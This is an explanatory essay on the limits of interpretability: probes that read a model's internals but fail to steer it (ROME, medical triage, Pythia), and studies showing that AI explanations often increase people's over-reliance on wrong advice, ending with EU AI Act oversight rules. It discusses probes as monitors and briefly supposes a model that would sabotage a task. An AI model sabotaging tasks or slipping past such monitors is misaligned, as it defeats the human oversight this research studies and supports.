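Mckernon and Shovelain give some evidence for this worry in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*. Two papers on improving AI capabilities named Anthropic's research on *induction heads*, parts of a model that help it continue repeated patterns, as a core motivation. Another of their examples, DeepMind's finding about how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power, is less convincing because it came from comparing training runs, not from looking inside a model. Mckernon and Shovelain suggest that researchers choose safer topics, such as what an AI system values instead of how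 it plans, and share some results only with selected groups. They concede that if cautious researchers left the field, companies would probably continue the work with less care.

A tool that can correct a model answers the complaint about insight without control, but attackers would want it too. Barez and colleagues favour open research despite this risk, arguing that progress in understanding complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders. They still advise researchers to withhold details of safety-critical mechanisms when the risk warrants it, and to help a developer fix a flaw in a deployed model before publishing an analysis of it.

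## Cases where a model was understood but could not be corrected

A developer can see exactly what is wrong inside a system and still have no way to correct it. Engineers knew about this problem long before language models existed. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, a system is *observable* if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs, and *controllable* if someone can move it into any state by choosing its inputs. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that a linear system has up to four parts, one for each combination of these properties, which can include a part that is "uncontrollable but completely observable".

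### A machine that fails in plain view

Take an invented machine with a temperature and a pressure, each measured as its distance from a safe setting. Every minute the temperature error T halves and the pressure error P doubles. The operator has one dial, u, which affects only the temperature:

next T = 0.5T + u

next P = 2P

A screen shows both errors. They start at 8 and 0.01, and the operator leaves the dial at zero:

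| Minute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature error | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| Pressure error | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 10.24 |

The operator could watch the pressure error grow a thousandfold, and no setting of the dial would have changed it.

Kalman's paper includes a test for each property. The matrix A describes how the errors change by themselves, B describes where the dial acts, and C describes what the screen shows. The *rank* of a set of lists is the number of independent directions among them, and a machine with two quantities needs a rank of 2 to pass each test.

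- For controllability, the lists are B = (1, 0), where the dial acts at once, and AB = (0.5, 0), where its effect is a minute later. Both lie along the temperature, so the rank is 1 and the machine fails.
- For observability, the lists are the rows of C and CA. The screen shows each error separately, so C already contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rank is 2 and the machine passes.

With n quantities, the lists continue up to Aⁿ⁻¹B and CAⁿ⁻¹, and the rank must be n.

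The machine would be observable even if the screen showed only the sum of the errors. C would then be (1, 1) and CA would be (0.5, 2), and the matrix with these two rows still has rank 2. The first two readings would be 8.01 and 4.02, and the only errors that satisfy both T + P = 8.01 and 0.5T + 2P = 4.02 are T = 8 and P = 0.01.

The reverse problem, which is just as serious, would arise if someone rewired the machine so that the dial added u to both errors but the screen showed only the temperature. B is now (1, 1) and AB is (0.5, 2), so the rank is 2 and the machine is controllable. C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.5, 0), so the rank is 1 and the machine is not observable.

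An operator who knew that the pressure error was 0.01 could bring it to zero a minute later by setting the dial to −0.02. An error of −0.01 would need a setting of +0.02, but the screen looks the same in both cases. Any setting shifts the pressure by the same amount in both cases, so the gap between the two possible errors doubles every minute, from 0.02 to 20.48 after ten minutes. By then, the pressure must be at least 10.24 away from its safe setting in at least one case.

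In *Kalman canonical form*, Lall works through a similar example and gets the same two ranks. In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, Gilbert (1963) warned that such "hidden instabilities" can physically damage a system. Both problems can occur together, as in one of Kalman's examples, a simple electrical circuit in which one combination of quantities can be controlled but not observed and another can be observed but not controlled.

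Language models don't fit this theory exactly. They are nonlinear, and Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about nonlinear systems in this context. A developer can also change any activation or weight, so no part of a model is out of reach in the way the pressure was. But changing the part where researchers can read something may not change the model's behaviour.

Some AI researchers have adopted the distinction. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines the two properties separately for models that control robots. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) uses a small artificial task in which the correct internal state is known exactly. A probe recovered part of that state almost perfectly, but the accuracy of a reading differed from its usefulness for control, so the paper reports both.

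### Where a model stores a fact, and where to change it

Meng and colleagues chose where to apply ROME's edits by averaging the results of their noise-and-restore experiment over many facts. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the location was right.

Hase and colleagues checked this one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT can change facts in this model by editing layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

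They gave each fact two scores at a given layer. The tracing score was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the activations there. The editing score measured how far an edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer, compared with the largest possible rise:

(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raised the new answer from 0.10 to 0.91 would score 0.81/0.90, or 0.9.

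If it were best to edit a fact where the model stores it, the two scores should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, their correlation was −0.13, which is slightly in the wrong direction. At most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained:

| Information used to predict editing success | Variation explained |
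|---|---|
| Tracing score | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The table makes tracing look a little worse than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer probably comes from low scores at the last layer. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, the choice of layer explained a smaller share of the variation, 58.5% on average, but tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

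One of those kinds of edit erased a fact, and knowing where the fact was stored ought to help with that. Tracing was most informative for an edit that closely imitated the tracing experiment by making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points, and that edit has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They admit this is puzzling, because later layers depend on correct information from earlier ones, and they leave the idea for others to test.

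GPT-J could be corrected in this experiment. The mistake was to infer that the best place to change a fact is where the model seems to store it. Edits worked about as well in places that the explanation behind ROME did not pick out, so ROME's success is weaker evidence for that explanation. Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The experiments covered only short English statements of fact and two models, neither with more than 6 billion weights.

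### Medical hazards that a probe could recognise

Attempts to correct language models mostly failed in a study of medical triage. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave models 400 patient cases and asked them to flag those that needed action, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. Qwen 2.5, a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights, flagged 65 of these, or 45%. A probe trained on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

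The researchers tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

- *Concept steering* used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down.
- *Feature steering* turned up 20 sparse autoencoder features in Qwen that were more active on hazardous cases.
- *Activation patching* took the average difference in Qwen's activations between hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed, and added this direction at layer 22.
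- *Truthfulness steering* did nearly the same thing at layer 23.

A method is useful only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, so the table gives both counts. The concept steering figures cover only the 132 hazards in cases that a doctor wrote for the study.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
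| Hazard concepts set high, within their normal range | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Feature steering, at either strength tried | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Truthfulness steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Truthfulness steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
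| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Turning off random concepts worked at least as well as turning off the hazard concepts, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. More than 99.9% of the concept values were below 0.01, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the named concepts contributed almost nothing to the output. Steerling-8B's developer designed it to be readable, but most of the computation that mattered for this task seems to have bypassed the named concepts.

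Feature steering changed none of the verdicts, although the researchers had found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They suggest that later layers compensated for the steering. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding a direction at one layer did change the same model's answers. The sparse autoencoder was also poor. The researchers had to train it themselves on only the 400 cases, about 63,000 tokens, and roughly 9% of its features were active on a typical token, which is not very sparse.

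Truthfulness steering had a real effect at high strength but left 60 of the 79 hazards uncorrected. The counts cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether the steering also made Qwen raise false alarms about harmless ones.

Comparing 98.2% with 45% overstates how much information the model contained but failed to use. The first figure is the probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases, and the second is the share of hazards that Qwen flagged. The probe classified about 96% of all cases correctly, and Qwen classified 70% correctly.

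Qwen also did better than the original count suggested. A program had searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the program found that Qwen had flagged 73% of the hazards, so about half of the 79 "missed" hazards were scoring errors. These errors also affect the steering results, because the researchers had calculated the steering directions from the difference between caught and missed hazards.

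It is also unclear whether the probe was detecting medical knowledge. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from cases that a doctor wrote, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from a US health insurance programme. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would get an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did much better, but it already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done most of its computation. Part of what it detected may have been writing style, and steering a model along a writing-style direction would not improve its medical judgement.

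Even by the more generous count, Qwen missed 39 hazards, and no method reliably corrected these errors. Basu and colleagues suggest training the model differently, changing several layers at once, or leaving the model unchanged and using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person.

### A property that was readable before it was useful

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied when in training a readable property becomes one that people can use to steer a model. Xun used Pythia, a family of public models whose developers also released copies saved during training, and tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training. The tasks were simple contrasts between possible answers, some with distracting information or a strong habit that favoured the wrong one.

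A probe could read the property with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from the first point tested, 1,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run. The models' own answers took far longer to improve. In the largest model, their AUROC was 0.52 at first, close to chance, and passed 0.9 only at the end of training.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations where the probe had read them, and compared the change in the model's preference for the right answer with the change produced by random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones, so steering had no clear effect. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it reduced that preference. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and the benefit had disappeared by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons, chance alone would put about two outside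 this range, and Xun accepts that the one success may be noise.

During training, the property became much more prominent along the probe's direction, by a factor of 57 in the largest model, but steering along that direction still barely affected the answers. Xun interprets this to mean that the direction became a better description of something the rest of the network mostly did not use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the same general point.

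As with the medical probe, it is unclear what Xun's probe had found. A probe that is almost perfect while the model is still guessing may be picking up something obvious in the wording of the question. In that case, the information has entered the network, but training has not yet produced anything that uses it.

Xun deliberately kept the intervention simple, adding one direction at one place, so that the edit would work the same way in every model and directly test whether a good direction for reading is also a good direction for steering. Stronger pushes didn't help either. The experiment didn't test changes to the weights or interventions that are themselves trained, and Xun doesn't claim that the result covers them. Measurement noise was also greater in larger models. In the two largest, it exceeded the biggest effect Xun measured in any model, so the results there rule out large effects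 but not small ones. A repeat with two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

Other properties seem to behave differently. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that steering for concepts such as emotions began to work partway through training, at different points even for anger and sadness.

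Xun concludes that the evidence for using probes to monitor a model is stronger than the evidence for using them to control it. Monitoring can be enough, but only if somebody is watching the screen and is willing to stop the machine. The operator who could not lower the pressure could still have switched the machine off seven minutes in, when the error reached 1.

### Whether better methods would close the gap

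The natural reply to these results is that the researchers steered with the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) supports this reply well. It distinguishes features that respond to something in the input from features that change the output, and reports that few features do both.

In Gemma 2, one feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up far enough to have an effect made the model just repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature barely responded to hair in the input, but turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Someone choosing features by the text that activates them would have picked the first, even though only the second produced fluent text.

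Arad and colleagues tested each feature by turning it up on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and checking whether the words associated with it became more likely. This takes one run of the model and no labelled examples. They then used only features with a strong effect in AxBench, the comparison in which sparse autoencoders had originally done so badly. These are the scores for steering at two layers of Gemma 2, where higher is better:

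| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, without selecting for effect | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Sparse autoencoder, strong effects only | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LoReFT, which trains a change to the activations | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The failed feature steering in the medical study fits this pattern. Basu and colleagues chose features that were more active on hazardous cases, so they selected them by their response to the input. They also steered at Qwen's middle layer, and in Gemma 2 the middle layers had few features of either kind. Better-chosen features might therefore have had more effect, but nobody has repeated the medical experiment with them.

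The direction in a model's activations that best separates two behaviours may work poorly for steering the model between them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports attempts to influence which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 followed. The direction that best separated the cases reached a success score of only 0.156 and made the model refuse or repeat itself, while the average of four separate probes reached 0.530. One other setting seemed to score 0.276, but 98% of its answers were repetitive loops that an automatic checker had graded as normal text.

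Sometimes a feature that researchers can read in a model can also be used to steer it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that a readable direction for language also reliably changed the language a model wrote in, though the best layer for this differed between models. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared layers in models that process speech. The correlation between a probe's accuracy at a layer and the benefit of steering there was 0.004 for the speaker's sex or gender in one model and 0.64 for age in another. A probe can therefore help suggest where to steer, but researchers still have to test whether steering there works.

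Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, think the field's incentives are partly to blame, because researchers can publish a finding about a model's internals without showing that it is useful. Orgad and colleagues want papers to name a decision that a finding supports, carry it out, and compare the result with prompting and fine-tuning. They note that findings about model internals inspired the family of methods that includes LoReFT, which beat LoRA in the table above. They concede that successful cases are a small part of the literature and that precise repairs are not yet fully practical.

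The reply is persuasive about sparse autoencoders, because Arad and colleagues improved the results by changing only which features they used. It is weaker as a general defence, because anyone can say after a failure that a better method would have worked. LoReFT also learns its intervention from examples, so its success comes more from training than from understanding a particular model. Prompting, which requires no understanding of the model's internals, still performed best.

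### What separates the failures from the successes

The accuracy of the reading does not separate them. Basu's probe had an AUROC of 98.2% and Xun's at least 99%, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have expected both to be excellent guides to correcting a model. The way researchers chose what to change seems to matter more:

| What researchers changed | Why they chose it | Result |
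|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter and other topics (PISCES) | The features made the topic's words more likely | Removed most of the topic with little other damage |
| "Toxic persona" and similar features | Turning them up made answers more harmful | Changed behaviour in both directions |
| Facts (ROME) | Restoring activations brought back the right answer | Worked, but also in layers that tracing did not favour |
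| Hazard features in Qwen | They were more active on hazardous cases | No effect |
| Probe directions in Pythia | They were best for reading the property | No clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations |

In the top three rows, researchers had seen that the part affected the output before they relied on it, while in the bottom two they knew only that it was associated with a property of the input. ROME shows that a causal test may not find the best place to edit, but such a test does at least show that the part can affect the output.

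Correcting a model's judgement across many situations is also harder than changing one fact. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, researchers need to change only one answer about one subject, and they can calculate the change. The medical hazards fell into 18 categories, including overdoses in children, suicide risk and patients who had stopped taking their medicine. Each needs different advice, and there may be no single direction that improves the model's judgement in all of them without spoiling the cases it already got right. The direction that Basu and colleagues used for truthfulness steering was only moderately similar to the one that separated hazardous from harmless cases, so whether Qwen acted on a hazard seems to have depended partly on something else.

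Steering can work on a broad target, since single persona features changed a model's behaviour across many unrelated conversations. Those features may be unusual because fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples had just strengthened them, which would make them easier to find and reverse. Qwen's tendency to miss hazards was an ordinary weakness, with no recent change to undo.

These cases also differ in model, task and method, and nobody has varied one factor at a time across all of them. The best-supported difference is between features that detect something in the input and features that affect the output, because Arad and colleagues tested it within the same models. Adjusting a feature that is active when a model lies may therefore not stop the model from lying.

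## Whether explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes

A developer who can't correct a model can still have a person review its output before it causes harm. Basu and colleagues suggested this for the medical hazards that Qwen missed, using a probe to send doubtful cases to a human. The last premise of the argument that explanations make AI safer is that this person acts well on what the explanation shows. Researchers can test this premise by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and varying what they see alongside it.

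### What to measure

A useful explanation makes people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is called *over-reliance*. Counting how many final answers are right can hide it. Suppose every question has two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one. If the AI is right with probability c, and people accept a share a of its correct advice and a share w of its wrong advice, their accuracy is

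c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − w)

Now imagine an explanation that simply makes people more agreeable. They accept 80% of correct advice instead of 70%, and 60% of wrong advice instead of 50%:

| How often the AI is right | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 54% | 48% |

In all three rows, people have become worse at catching mistakes, but researchers testing the AI in the top row would report that the explanation helped.

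An experiment must also include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it used only cases in which the advice was correct. The study can show that explanations make people more willing to take good advice, but not whether the same people would have refused bad advice.

Ratings of trust or satisfaction are a poor measure of whether explanations help people catch mistakes, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer also raises them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation from language models. People gave the best ratings to explanations that argued for the AI's answer, calling them helpful 83% of the time. The group that saw these explanations also accepted more wrong answers than any other group.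 *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, some had a model that used two factors, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others had one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and the rest saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same price for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

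The visible two-factor model is about as transparent as a model can be. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it were the best at predicting its output, an ability that is roughly what Lipton meant by simulatability.

The researchers then showed everyone a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its price was far too high. People who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, but they corrected the price less than people who didn't see them. In a milder case with two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price.

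The result held when the researchers divided all the prices by ten to match typical US homes. It disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before learning there was a model. In the fourth, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price, but made no significant difference when a note pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

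The weights did help the researchers find the fault. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the model and noticing that it would overvalue bathrooms. They had time and were looking for a weakness, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Showing a model's workings to an inspector may therefore be worthwhile even when showing them to everyday users is not. The participants were also members of the public, and an estate agent might have done better.

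### When explanations persuade

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of them, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. With an AI that good, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score.

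Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in a review or a short written argument for a law school question.

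On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. When people saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, their accuracy rose to 89%. It was 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could easily see the AI's mistakes about books without help, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

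Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with these low-confidence recommendations, but they still had to find the right answer, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Doctors and a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

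They then received advice from a reasonably accurate model in some cases and a deliberately biased one in others. For example, one biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
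| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmap for the age-biased model highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. So the heatmap appears to have accurately shown what the model relied on, and people who knew where pneumonia occurs could see the fault. Some of them diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

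The heatmaps' benefit against biased advice was about two points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would not offset the harm from the biased advice.

Heatmaps also added little in a smaller experiment where the AI helped. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. Only eight of the studies in the review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias.

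### Trials with language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent sentences, which might be easier to use than highlighted pixels or lists of weights. Palod and colleagues tested this with questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and there were 25 people in each group:

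| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| A summary of the model's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people shown the full written reasoning did just as well overall, with both groups judging 60.4% of answers correctly. The full reasoning led people to accept many more correct answers and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. The two-sided explanation looks better for preventing harm because people accepted fewer wrong answers with it. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, though, so the seven-point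 difference could easily be chance.

People were bad at telling whether the written reasoning helped them. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent trial, in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. A control group worked without AI. The others had help from GPT-4, which gave them a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who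 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. Radiologists followed only 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, compared with 63% to 80% of the list's wrong first choices, which supports this view. But they followed about the same share of wrong plain diagnoses, 25% to 31%, so that comparison doesn't support it. They accepted more of the correct diagnoses when these came with reasoning.

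GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. The benefit of the reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, though this also removed cases where the format could have mattered most. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, as in the older studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

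Many other experiments fit the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

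Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help was associated with larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without, and because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. They measured overall performance, not how often people rejected wrong advice, so an explanation that made people follow an accurate AI more closely would produce the same result.

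The newer studies strengthen the case for explanations, especially written ones. They give good evidence that explanations can help people use correct advice, but much weaker evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes, which matters more for safety.

### When checking is easier than starting again

Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking an AI's answer as a decision in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. Participants solved mazes with help from an AI. When the task was hard, people who were shown explanations used them and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. Paying people a bonus for doing the task well also reduced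 over-reliance.

Accepting an AI system's advice without checking it can be sensible. Suppose that 10% of the advice is wrong and that the user loses ten minutes to each mistake. A user who accepts everything loses one minute per case on average, which is less than the five minutes it would take to redo the work. If checking an explanation takes 30 seconds and catches 80% of the mistakes, it is worthwhile, because 30 seconds of checking prevents an average loss of 48 seconds. But if only 1% of the advice is wrong, the same check prevents an average loss of about five seconds and is no longer worthwhile.

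People have less reason to check a system as it gets better, even if its remaining mistakes are serious. The problem is worse when a mistake harms someone else, such as a patient or a loan applicant, because the user then gains too little from checking to justify the effort.

An explanation must also give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but barely helped them decide whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added little to what people could learn by reading the text themselves, as when the word "delicious" is highlighted in a beer review.

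Links to sources help more, because readers can open them and check whether they support the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones. It adds that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help.

A source or a worked calculation gives evidence about the answer, whereas a heatmap describes what the model did. Evidence about the answer can be useful even if it isn't faithful to the model's reasoning. For example, a reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the model found it. But a correct proof doesn't show whether the same model would sabotage a different task, so people who want to detect bad intentions still need information about the model.

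### A "false hope" or the wrong kind of model

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current explanations of medical AI a "false hope". They argued that a heatmap shows which area of an image influenced a model, but not which feature there mattered or whether it made sense to use that area. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues would instead rely on thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, and leave explanations mainly to developers and auditors looking for faults.

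*To explain or not to explain?*, a review of explanations in clinical software, warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that people should not rely on explanations added to an opaque model. In a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence, she argued that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. But she proposes a different remedy for high-stakes decisions, which is to build models that people can read from the start, such as short lists of rules. She argues that these are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful factors, such as a person's age or number of previous offences.

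The apartment experiments count against one reason for adopting Rudin's proposal. Participants had a simple, readable model and still didn't notice its worst mistake. But the researchers found that mistake by reading the weights, and a doctor could likewise find the dangerous asthma rule by reading a small decision tree. Readable models are therefore valuable mainly because people can inspect them before using them.

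Testing alone could have missed a fault like the one in Jabbour's age-biased model, because such a model would look accurate in a hospital where most very old patients with respiratory failure have pneumonia. Where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, Rudin's advice to use the readable one therefore seems sound, and people who follow it can still run the tests that Ghassemi and colleagues want. Her advice is harder to apply to X-rays, where each input is a grid of pixels, and nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

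### What the EU AI Act expects of people

The European Union's AI Act relies on human overseers for *high-risk* systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limits and known or foreseeable risks.

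Article 14 requires the design to let people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for problems, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for standalone systems in eight categories of use. The date for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers is August 2028. The delay did not change the oversight requirements or the separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to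 its timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes mostly just gave Brussels more time.

The Act assumes that a competent person with good information and the power to overrule a system will notice when it is wrong. US regulators have made a similar assumption. According to the University of Michigan, the Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Jabbour's clinicians were competent and free to ignore the advice, and those with heatmaps could see that the model was relying on the wrong part of the body, but their accuracy still fell.

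Article 14 of the Act addresses part of this problem by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But a general reminder is much weaker than the warning that worked in the apartment experiment, which identified exactly which case was unusual and why.

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If the same convincing picture misleads both of them, the second person adds little protection. Article 14 does not require a provider to measure this with real users, but a provider could do so by mixing known wrong matches into the overseers' work and counting how many they reject.
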